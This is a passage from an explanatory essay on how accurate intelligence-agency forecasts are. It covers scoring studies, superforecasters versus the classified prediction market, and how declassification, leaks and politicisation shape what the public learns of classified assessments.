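Stastny and Lehner replied that a correlation between readers' own forecasts and their interpretations did not prove bias. If someone guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies a forecast from a weather website, the two sets of numbers will correlate closely because both are high in summer and low in winter. To estimate how much correlation would arise without bias, Stastny and Lehner compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced them. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both sets of numbers came from the same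 reader. This suggested that readers' own views explained only about 12% of the variation in their interpretations (0.43² − 0.26²).

Their reply is convincing about the size of the bias, but it doesn't show that the analysts who wrote the reports were poor forecasters. In 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, two readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. Stastny and Lehner accept that a report may have no single correct reading, and say that they measured the reports as readers understood them. The study is therefore a good test of what readers take from the reports, but a weak test of the analysts' private judgment. The public is in a worse position than those five readers, since newspapers usually carry only a sentence or two of an assessment.

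Readers' own forecasts still improved on average after they read the reports, with their Brier scores falling from 0.194 to 0.150, although the forecasts got worse almost as often as they got better. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the forecast that the report seemed to make, and 32 of those moves brought the reader closer to the truth. The sample is small, but it suggests that the analysts' explanations of a situation could be more useful than their odds.

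Wording probably explains much of the difference between the Canadian and American results. The Canadian analysts supplied their own numbers, while scorers of the American reports relied on readers' interpretations. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of the Canadian work and found that accuracy fell substantially if users relied on their own understanding of the probability words. The questions also differed. The Canadians scored statements that analysts had chosen to make, but Stastny and Lehner often had to turn a vague passage about, say, rising violence into a precise question with a deadline and a minimum number of deaths. The analysts who wrote a report may never have considered the question in that form.

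### How sure are officials?

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four military colleges, including the US National War College, and many were officers around the rank of colonel. Each estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

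When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but the penalty for their overconfidence roughly cancelled it out.

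The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were shown was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others for the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A general who asks "will our plan work?" may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one who asks "will our plan fail?", even from the same staff.

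Friedman showed some officials, chosen at random, how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes reading this, and their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). That is a real improvement for two minutes of reading, but the score is still worse than they would have got by answering 50% every time.

These results are almost the opposite of the Canadian ones, where analysts were too cautious. The survey measured quick intuitions, and most respondents were not intelligence analysts. The Canadian forecasts went through managers and often colleagues, and the analysts expected to answer for them. Friedman says it isn't clear whether official procedures generally reduce overconfidence or make it worse. Still, an official giving reporters off-the-cuff odds of victory is probably working in conditions closer to the survey's than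 to those of a written report. Friedman advises treating claims that something is likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and applying the same correction to other people's advice.

### Why don't agencies publish their scores?

From 1955 to about 1962, US agencies regularly reviewed whether their earlier estimates had proved right, producing some 150 studies. The reviewers found most of the main conclusions sound and often explained the errors frankly, but they gave no percentages. Kent later recalled that his office was relieved when the reviews gradually stopped.

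Smith tried to compile a score himself and concluded that it was impossible. He thought a full audit of nearly twenty years of estimates would cover at least 25,000 judgments. Many depended on conditions that were never met, and others concerned facts that nobody ever learned. American policy could also prevent a forecast event, much as an attacker may call off an attack after a warning.

Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that these problems limit a score but don't make it useless. Hospitals can't measure every aspect of good care, but they still record how many patients survive. Anyone can check the calibration of several hundred estimates, even though no single one can be called right or wrong with certainty. A handful of people, each checking one judgment a day, could keep up with the volume that Smith described. Friedman and Zeckhauser also don't think that analysts would need to put numbers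 in published papers, since each could record a probability privately or use the middle of the official range.

They also argue that scoring would protect the agencies. When the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised almost everyone, members of Congress held hearings on another intelligence failure, and the agencies had no overall record to show in their defence. Scoring might also improve forecasts. Nicholas Miller, whose work Friedman summarises, examined 199 American judgments about whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons. The judgments were badly overconfident at first but improved with time, which Miller attributed to analysts learning from their early failures.

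Resistance to scoring is partly institutional. Lehner and colleagues found that many people in the intelligence agencies preferred critical reviews of one another's work to measurement. Mandel and Barnes suspect that some are nervous about what a scorecard would reveal. A programme to improve performance also implies that performance needs improving, which is awkward for an agency to tell the politicians who fund it.

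Some scoring happens in private. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the agency tracks its judgments and that the results look like baseball fielding percentages, which usually exceed 95%. He may be right, but without seeing the questions, outsiders can't tell how many were as easy as Smith feared.

### How many of these forecasts were about wars?

Nobody has published a score for forecasts of how wars end, and the existing studies can't be used to calculate one. The Canadian analysts covered the Middle East and Africa in years that included Iraq's civil war and the fall of Gaddafi, so some of their forecasts probably concerned the course of a war. But the public data file, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists each forecast's difficulty, importance and outcome but not its subject. The war forecast that Mandel and Barnes quote is about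 whether two countries would go to war. Most of the forecasts also looked ahead about a year or less, whereas the war in Ukraine has lasted almost five years.

The American reports covered more than thirty regions, and Stastny and Lehner disguised their examples because the subjects were sensitive. Friedman did ask officials whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Most of Friedman's other questions were about present facts, and the officials were even more overconfident when asked about the future.

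A separate score for war outcomes would be hard to produce even with full access, because there are so few wars. Suppose an agency that is right 60% of the time in the long run forecast the winners of 20 wars. It would have about a one-in-eight chance of getting 15 or more right, and so of appearing to be right at least 75% of the time. It would take decades to see enough wars to distinguish a 60% forecaster from a 75% one, and by then different analysts would be writing the estimates.

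## Do forecasters without clearances do as well?

Wars end too rarely to score many forecasts of who will win them, but shorter-term questions about world affairs can be scored every month. In 2013 and 2014, people with and without security clearances forecast the same 139 events. The result is the main evidence for the popular claim that amateurs forecast world events 30% better than analysts who can read secret intelligence.

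### Where the 30% came from

The claim first appeared in *More Chatter Than Needed*, David Ignatius's Washington Post column of 1 November 2013. He was writing about the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament that the intelligence agencies funded. A participant had told him that the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages. Edward Snowden had exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance that year, and Ignatius used the figure to argue that the agency was gathering more data than it could use well.

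IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran the tournament and chose five teams from universities and industry. Each team had to combine many people's guesses into the most accurate probabilities it could. Two members of the winning team describe the tournament in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Forecasters had to say, for example, whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a certain date, whether North Korea would test another nuclear device and how low the price of oil would fall. The Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

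The volunteers weren't professional forecasters, but they all had at least a bachelor's degree, more than two-thirds had studied further, and as a group they were well above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Each year the organisers picked the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together.

The study that people now cite for the 30% came after the column. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues took 139 questions from its third year that had also run on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), the classified play-money market. The project's best method of pooling forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the classified market, so the pooled forecasts were 34.7% more accurate. Tournament scorers often add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no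 question. If Goldstein's team did this, 0.23 is a respectable score, much better than a coin toss. The percentage is the same under either scoring method.

Goldstein's paper has circulated only as a draft, and many readers know it through *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, written partly under pseudonyms. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, co-author of a University of Pennsylvania white paper on forecasting, wrote that someone had leaked information about the tournament to Ignatius.

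Ignatius can't have seen Goldstein's full results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest that he may have seen forecasts from the year before. Nobody has published the figures behind the column, so outsiders can examine only the later study.

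### How the outsiders pooled their forecasts

The winning method, which Goldstein's team called All Surveys Logit, used only the latest forecast from each selected volunteer. It gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising profile on psychological tests. It then combined the weighted forecasts and pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

Suppose three volunteers put the chance that a ceasefire will last until June at 80%, 70% and 50%, and get weights of 3, 2 and 1 based on their records. The weighted average is 72%, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. A simple way to make the forecast more extreme is to square the odds, which gives 6.4 to 1, or 86%. Squaring the odds improves the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.02 if the ceasefire lasts, but worsens it from 0.51 to 0.75 if the ceasefire fails.

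Pushing the average forecast further from 50% works when the forecasters know different things. If two people start at 50% and each learns a separate clue that raises their estimate to 70%, their average is 70%. Someone who knew both clues would be at 84%, because each clue multiplies the odds by 2.33. If both had learned the same clue, 70% would be right and pushing it higher would make the forecast overconfident.

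The right amount of pushing therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Volunteers scattered around the world probably shared less than analysts who read the same classified reports, so a formula fitted to the volunteers might have needed adjusting for the analysts.

### What the 34.7% doesn't measure

The two groups in Goldstein's comparison differed in their members, their information, and how the organisers combined their answers. Only the difference in information has to do with secrets.

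This is the main criticism that technicalities and colleagues make, and their best evidence comes from the same study. The Good Judgment Project also ran its own prediction market, which did about as well as the classified one, so the outsiders' lead mostly disappeared when both sides used a market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the classified market.

The two markets may have tied because secret information didn't help on these questions. Or it may have helped, and the outsiders made up the difference through training and motivation. The project taught volunteers probabilistic reasoning, and one commenter on the review says the volunteers received $150 in gift cards for a year's work. Access could even have hurt, if analysts gave secret reports too much weight or if, as the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock suggested to Ignatius, too much information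 overwhelmed them.

The classified market was also lightly traded. It drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, whereas a few hundred of the project's volunteers made more than 150,000 in two years. When few people trade, a mistaken price can stand for weeks because nobody corrects it. However, the classified market used an automated trader that always quoted a price, so participants didn't have to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets of this kind do better on questions that attract few trades.

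Its play money may have mattered too. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that, except in sport, markets forecast better when traders risk real money. The few studies that technicalities and colleagues found on the subject were inconclusive.

Their review treats polls as generally better than markets, but much of All Surveys Logit's lead over both markets may have come from finding the best volunteers and giving their forecasts more weight. All Surveys Logit gave extra weight to people with good records, which a market does only indirectly, as good traders accumulate more to bet with. The published version of *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers, 2024) compared polls and markets using small groups of elite forecasters and found the two methods statistically tied. It also found that small elite groups beat larger, less select ones.

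A member of the project made a similar point in an interview that AI Impacts quotes, saying that the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, about the same margin by which the superforecasters beat the project's own market. On those figures, having a clearance made roughly no difference to accuracy on the tournament's questions, but forecasters with good records did much better than others.

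### Good Judgment's reply

The winning pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yet many writers, including members of the project in a 2017 paper, have said that superforecasters beat the analysts. After Arb's review appeared, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledged that imprecise wording on their company's website had added to the confusion. They also said that Good Judgment had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

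They still defended the broader claim, using data from the following year, when the superforecasters had their own prediction market. The company found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. Since All Surveys Logit had beaten the classified market by 34.7% the year before, they argued that this was the closest available comparison between a superforecaster market and the classified one.

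The argument has two weaknesses. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the two comparisons used different questions in different years. Still, it is reasonable to think that a market of superforecasters would have beaten the classified market in 2013. That wouldn't settle how much secret information helps, because the agencies never picked out their own top 2% and gave them a market. A fair test would compare a team of superforecasters with a team of the best forecasters who have clearances.

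Another complaint is that the researchers chose All Surveys Logit from about twenty methods after seeing the results, and the best of twenty will usually look better than it is. Goldstein's team answered that several of the other methods were within 2% of it, so luck in the choice can't explain a gap of 34.7%.

A quirk in the scoring may have helped the volunteers a little more. The tournament averaged each forecaster's daily scores over the days a question stayed open. If the question was "Will the government fall by June?" and the government fell in the first week, only a few days counted, whereas if it survived, the first week was a small part of a long average. A forecaster could therefore gain by giving too high a probability at first and lowering it later. The volunteers' rewards depended on this score, while traders in the two markets had no such incentive. Nobody has estimated how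 much difference this made.

### Were the analysts using secrets at all?

Ruhl raised the more basic doubt that participants in the classified market may have been forecasting outside their specialities. They chose their own questions, so an expert on the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. Some may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. An analyst later told interviewers that he had thought of its users as "people who were bored in the IC" (intelligence community).

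Analysts with clearances also can't see everything. Agencies divide their secrets into compartments, so an analyst on one desk may never see another desk's best sources. An in-house market works well only if analysts from different desks can trade on the same question, which the Lowy Institute article notes is hard to reconcile with the compartments. The classified market's price on a Syrian question may have come mostly from people whose knowledge of Syria came from newspapers.

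The overall result also depends on the mix of questions. All 139 ran within a single year, which should have favoured the analysts, because secret information is most useful when it is fresh. But no informant could have revealed how low the oil price would fall. If half the questions were of that kind, secret information could have helped a lot on the other half and still made only a modest difference overall. The study provides even less evidence about wars that last for years, since the tournament's questions had to close in time to be scored.

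### The experiment nobody has run

Isolating the value of secrets would take an experiment with the same people, the same questions and the same way of pooling forecasts. An agency could recruit several hundred people with clearances who don't already work on the subjects involved. For each question, it would randomly assign half to read the relevant classified reports along with public sources, and the rest to read only public sources. The groups would change with each question, so everyone would forecast sometimes with secrets and sometimes without. The agency would then pool each group's forecasts by the same method, but it would fit the final adjustment toward 0 or 100 percent separately, because people in one group would have more evidence in common than people in the other.

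The experiment would need many questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to secrets improved the average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17, and that the gap between the two groups varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the agency would need about (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.03)², or 196 questions, where 2.8 is the standard multiplier for a test of this kind. Goldstein had 139. If the improvement were half as large, the agency would need four times as many questions.

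Sorting the questions in advance into secrets and mysteries would also help. If access to classified information helped equally with both, the distinction would be less useful than most writers on intelligence think.

The study by Stastny and Lehner came fairly close to this design, because the same five people forecast the same events before and after reading a classified report. But all five had worked with classified material before, the reports were not assigned at random, and they contained the writers' reasoning as well as secret information.

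technicalities and colleagues list another near miss. Researchers collected 152 forecasts from the classified market, from individual intelligence experts and from InTrade, a public market that used real money, on closely matching topics. InTrade's average score was so good that a typical forecast must have been below 4% or above 96%. The reviewers suspected that the questions were easy or that the traders were lucky. An easy question gives secrets little room to help.

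Only one study in the review compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that unpublished study, the forecasters did about 3% better. The experts were health professionals, so the study has little bearing on the value of secret information, but it suggests that organised groups of generalists and specialists may forecast about equally well.

### The CIA's test of a forecasting model

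In the 1980s the CIA compared its analysts' forecasts with those of a computer model. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had built the model on game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose. Experts specify who has a stake in a decision, what each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. The model then simulates the bargaining and predicts what the parties will settle on.

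Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with the model, reported that it was right 90% of the time. In a magazine profile excerpted in *The New Nostradamus*, he said the main difference between the model and the analysts was precision, because the analysts' forecasts were vague by comparison even when they were right.

The model's information came largely from the agency's own analysts, though people sometimes cite the result as another win for outsiders over spies. The test compared methods using roughly the same information, so it did not measure the value of secrets. It suggests that the agency could have made sharper forecasts from what it already knew.

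Tetlock didn't think the CIA's figure should count for much. He argued that forecasters should test their methods in open competition and publish them in journals where other scholars can check them. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) replied that he and others had published hundreds of forecasts before the events, some in direct competition with rival models. One set concerned the run-up to the 1991 Gulf War. He also acknowledged that rivals had done better in a large 2006 test on European Union decisions, but said his newer model outperformed them on the same data.

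The published record resolves part of Tetlock's objection, but it mostly covers bargaining over policy, where the parties and their positions are fairly well known. A war's outcome also depends on what happens in battle, which the experts who supply the model's inputs can't predict any better than other people.

### Why the classified market closed

The agencies let the ICPM lapse in 2020, when its funding ran out. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz asked 25 current and former officials why the market and the tournament's methods had so little effect. One estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in all the time it ran, or about two a year. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to put the results of a prediction poll into a finished report.

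The researchers sorted the answers under five headings, and an answer could fall under more than one.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had nothing to gain, and no office was responsible | 15 |
| Lack of interest among decision-makers | 14 |
| Little awareness of how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 2 |
| Distrust of a method that gives no reasons | 2 |

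No agency took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council took it on at first and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service wasn't a research agency's job. One interviewee said, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Another suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. A third called the method disruptive because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior analyst's.

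Feder had described similar resistance to the political model at the CIA. In his account, the agency saw analysts as people who write reports, and saw people who used models as "methodologists". The model and the market both scored well, but neither changed how the agencies wrote their estimates.

Some of the decision-makers' indifference was reasonable. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another said that officials struggled to use a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the market didn't supply. A president deciding whether to keep arming an ally needs to know what could make the ally collapse, which he can't learn from a market price of 35 cents.

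Sceptics are probably underrepresented in the interviews, because the researchers found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting work and all three researchers had published with members of the Good Judgment team. The interviewees may also have been wrong about why the market closed. Still, this fairly sympathetic group rarely complained that the market was hard to use, and nobody seems to have closed it because its forecasts were bad.

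The researchers also asked whether a future platform should be classified. Of the 18 people who gave an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified one, six wanted both kinds, and three wanted only a classified one. Half were therefore willing to do without secret information to get more participants and easier sharing. One person who disagreed feared that an open platform would cause leaks.

Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended building both a classified and an unclassified platform and using prediction polls instead of a market. If the agencies posted the same questions on both and pooled the answers the same way, they would also be running much of the missing experiment. The two groups of forecasters would still differ, unless some people with clearances agreed to forecast on the open platform without using classified information.

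## What reaches the public, and does secrecy make it look better than it is?

Forecasts on the classified prediction market at least came with a numerical probability. By the time a classified assessment reaches the public, it has usually lost its probability, whether that was a number or a word, and often much more. What is missing depends on how the assessment became public.

Suppose analysts write that a government under air attack is "unlikely" (a 20% to 45% chance) to fall within a year unless the attackers send ground troops. One agency disagrees and puts the chance at about even. At a hearing, the Director of National Intelligence tells senators that the analysts don't expect the government to fall. A cabinet secretary who dislikes the campaign then says that intelligence shows bombing can't work, and a newspaper puts that in its headline. Someone who sees only the headline will think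 the government has almost no chance of falling.

### From the analyst to the newspaper

| Route | Who chooses what comes out | What usually goes missing | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned declassification | The president or an agency head | Sources, dissents and pages that don't help the case | A published text or briefing slide, with officials ready to discuss it |
| Testimony | Agency heads, and the senators who question them | Details kept for the closed session | A named official at a hearing, with a transcript |
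| Official's paraphrase | The official | The agency, date, probability words and dissents | "The intelligence shows", with no document |
| Leak | An anonymous source, then a reporter | Most of the paper, including its conditions | "People familiar with the assessment" |
| Records request | Government reviewers, after somebody asks | Whatever they black out | A document that a journalist or campaign group obtained |

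Testimony is often the best of these sources for learning what a forecast depended on, because the transcript includes the questions. James Clapper's 2011 forecast that Gaddafi would prevail looks much more reasonable when read alongside the senators' remarks about a no-fly zone. But while several agencies have usually reviewed the written statement for a hearing, a spoken answer may be only the speaker's view.

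An anonymous source may have official permission to talk. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen calls an authorised disclosure a "plant". He argues that governments put up with many real leaks partly because those leaks make plants believable. Readers can seldom tell from a story itself whether it came from a leak or a plant. If the story embarrasses the administration and officials attack it, as Hegseth did with the early damage assessment of June 2025, it probably came from a real leak.

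Reporters also drop qualifiers and blur distinctions, even when they have the document. In 2025 the US government released a National Intelligence Council memo about Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Associated Press wrote that the council had found no coordination between the gang and Venezuela's government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reported the finding that Venezuela's government was "most likely" not directing the gang. The second version leaves room for doubt and covers only direction, which is narrower than coordination.

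Records requests tend to produce the fullest texts, but they are slow. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons came out in versions dated 2003, 2004 and 2018, according to the footnotes of a Yale Law Journal piece by Dudding. In the winter of 2002, members of the public judging the case for war had only a white paper that the CIA had published that October. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that this paper left out phrases such as "we judge", which had marked conclusions as opinions. It also didn't name the agencies that disagreed, and it omitted one dissent, about Iraq's drones.

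### Publishing secrets to influence Russia

Governments usually publish intelligence to influence events. *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (2025), from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, lists deterrence, allied cohesion and credibility among the aims and describes a trend towards disclosure.

The best-known example is the series of American and British disclosures before Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2021 the US government showed reporters its summary of Russia's troop build-up. In January it said Russia had sent saboteurs to stage an attack as an excuse to invade. Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. In early February American officials said Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity, with actors playing mourners. They hoped that exposing such plans would deny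 Putin a pretext and persuade doubtful allies.

These aims determined which intelligence the government released. It published its intelligence on Russia's intentions, which was largely right. It did not publish its forecast that Ukraine would lose quickly, which would have done little to encourage anyone to send weapons. The public heard that forecast from anonymous officials and accounts of closed briefings. The official releases therefore made the agencies' understanding of the coming war look better than it was.

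Some of the released material was also weaker than it sounded. In April 2022 NBC News reported that the US had released intelligence its analysts had low confidence in, to deter Russia or keep Putin off balance. President Biden had warned that Russia might use chemical weapons, but officials told NBC there was no evidence that Russia had brought any near Ukraine. A government that wants to prevent an attack has good reason to warn of one it considers only possible, so readers should discount such warnings when estimating how likely an attack is.

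Disclosures of this kind are also very hard to check afterwards. The fake atrocity film never appeared, but that could be because publicity made Russia drop the plan or because the plan never existed.

Readers have a better chance of checking official claims when the documents themselves are published. In July 2026 the Trump administration released a collection of classified papers to support its claim that China had interfered in the 2020 presidential election. The historian Tom Griffin notes that the administration was trying to use the council's authority, but that the Associated Press read the papers and concluded they showed the opposite (Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*). Bill Pulte, then acting Director of National Intelligence, had wanted to publish more of the text than the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, would accept. The two men raised their voices over it before Pulte gave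 way, according to Lillis, Holmes and colleagues in *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, a CNN report.

Jay Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, had set up a team to declassify old files. Former officials accused her of selectively releasing material on Russia's interference in the 2016 election that supported Trump's views. Palmer (2026), citing The New York Times, reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that Clayton, who took over in August, has since disbanded the team as wasteful.

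### What counts as politicisation?

Politicisation means bending intelligence to suit a policy or a party. The crudest way is to make analysts change a conclusion, but officials can get much the same effect by choosing the questions or quoting only the convenient answers.

Policymakers' questions influenced which Iraq issues analysts studied. The CIA's review team under Richard Kerr found that officials asked so persistently about links between Saddam and al-Qaeda that analysts made repeated, deliberately aggressive searches for them. Paul Pillar, who was in charge of the intelligence community's assessments of Iraq, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that no policymaker asked him for one until a year into the war. An agency that spends its time on one question will produce many papers about it, and the number of papers can make the subject look more alarming than the evidence in any of them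 does.

Policymakers may also challenge analysts for good reasons. Griffin quotes Paul Wolfowitz, later a leading advocate of the Iraq war, complaining in 1995 that analysts used their independence to hide ignorance or policy bias, and that nobody could question them. His record on Iraq weakens his case, but analysts do have biases. An official who asks for the evidence behind a judgment may improve it, though finding a conclusion inconvenient is not a good reason to ask for a different one.

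The official inquiries into the Iraq weapons estimate mostly blamed the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the intelligence or had no support in it. It blamed a collective assumption that Iraq had banned weapons, and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions. Several Democrats on the committee disputed the finding about pressure. In 2005 the WMD Commission also found no political distortion of the analysis, but said that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism.

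That commission had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence, but it criticised the agencies' daily briefs to the president as more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. The briefs' repeated headlines gave the impression that many sources had confirmed a story when there were very few, so the president, despite his access, could be misled in some of the same ways as a newspaper reader.

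Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist who also advised the CIA, thought the inquiries got the explanation wrong. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the analysts' conclusion was the most plausible one. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors, and put up with years of sanctions that he might have ended by proving he was disarmed, which was hard to explain if he had nothing to hide. Jervis thought better methods would have made the analysts less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

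He also doubted that political pressure explained the error. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed much the same thing, and American analysts had believed it before George W. Bush took office. Officials had pushed harder for a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda, but the CIA had largely resisted that pressure. Joshua Rovner replied in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that the agencies' judgments had been more cautious earlier and became more certain as the White House made its public case for war.

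The two arguments are more compatible than they first appear. Jervis explains well why analysts believed Iraq had the weapons, and Rovner explains well why they stopped expressing doubt. For outsiders, the certainty did more damage than the mistaken belief. Readers told that Iraq "probably" had weapons, and that the evidence was thin, might still have wanted the inspectors to finish their work.

After the war, Congress required common analytic standards and an ombudsman analysts could complain to about pressure. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), a former CIA analyst and a former FBI official, judge in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that the standards helped only modestly, and they point out that the ombudsman reports to the same leaders who might be applying the pressure.

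### The dismissals at the National Intelligence Council

In spring 2025 the Trump administration was deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, arguing that Venezuela's government was behind Tren de Aragua. The council's memo on the gang contradicted that claim. The memo became public in May after a records request, and about a week later Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. Gabbard's office said they opposed the president but gave no examples.

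The Associated Press noted that new administrations often replace senior officials, but the timing looks bad, and so do the earlier exchanges. Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, had pressed Collins to "rethink" the assessment, according to Curlee and Feinberg. The New York Times obtained an email in which Kent asked for some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. That request was about the document's political effect, and it is hard to defend as the kind of challenge Wolfowitz had in mind. The council did not change its conclusion.

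Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) makes the same argument about a wider series of firings and cancelled security clearances. The memo was about a gang, but an analyst writing about a war the president had started would have drawn the same conclusion.

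Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's headquarters to her own office's buildings. In August 2025 she announced that several other units would merge into the council. She abolished two more, the External Research Council and the Strategic Futures Group, which she accused of "injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work (Axios, *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, 2025). The Strategic Futures Group had written the *Global Trends* reports, which look about twenty years ahead and draw heavily on scholars outside government. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* points out that all this happened without any change in the relevant laws.

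The larger losses came in June 2026 under Pulte, who also removed Will Ruger, the official overseeing the council. A US official told CNN in July that the council was "severely understaffed" and that the Office of the Director had become a place for intelligence officers to avoid. The post of deputy officer for Russia had been empty since 2025.

Both parties broadly agreed that the office had grown too large, and many of the people Pulte claimed to have fired went back to their home agencies. His critics feared that he would use secret intelligence against the president's opponents, but CNN reported that this did not happen. Clayton reportedly wants the office to return to its traditional job of coordinating the agencies. Gabbard said she was removing politics from intelligence. *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, a 2025 journal article, has a subtitle that begins "Both Sides Agree",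 and both sides do agree that intelligence is politicized, though each blames the other.

The task force she created to root out politicisation seems to have done some damage itself. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald traced the breakdown in joint analysis with the CIA to a feud over it. The CIA has also withdrawn some of its own finished reports. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and thought its analysis was strong.

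After Collins's dismissal, the council's analysts still concluded in February 2026 that a war was unlikely to bring down Iran's government. Griffin notes that the administration declined to say whether Trump had been briefed on their report before he attacked. But most of the departures came later, so the February forecast is less reassuring about what the council writes now.

### The secrecy heuristic

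Readers can also be biased in favor of information because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested for this bias in three experiments, reported in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In the first, people advising on foreign political candidates gave more weight to information that the experimenters had described as secret.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995, one by the State Department and the other by the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The papers took opposite sides on whether the US should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between two foreign countries. The researchers told each participant that one paper, chosen at random, had been classified and that the other had always been public. Most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, the researchers wrote in The New York Times' *Do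 You Wanna Know a Secret?*.

In the third experiment, all participants read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some were told it had been secret, and the rest that it had always been public. The first group rated the memo more useful, important and accurate, and thought the National Security Council's decisions based on it were wiser. A president who says he acted on secret intelligence may therefore make the decision, as well as the information, look better.

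The effect was not large. In *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, Richey (2013) gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. The gap of 0.53 is about a twentieth of the scale. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of two points, the gap would be roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small effect. The secrecy label might matter more outside the laboratory, where the public usually can't read the secret document and has little else to go on.

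Participants in these experiments judged old policy papers, something most people never do at work. *Seduced by Secrecy – Perplexed by Complexity* (Pedersen and Jansen, 2019) compared how secret and open sources affect the perceived credibility of intelligence and people's confidence in their analysis, this time in an intelligence setting. As the title suggests, secrecy had some influence there too. Officials deferred to the agencies on Iraq's weapons but not on its politics, which fits the same pattern, though they may also have liked the conclusions of the weapons papers.

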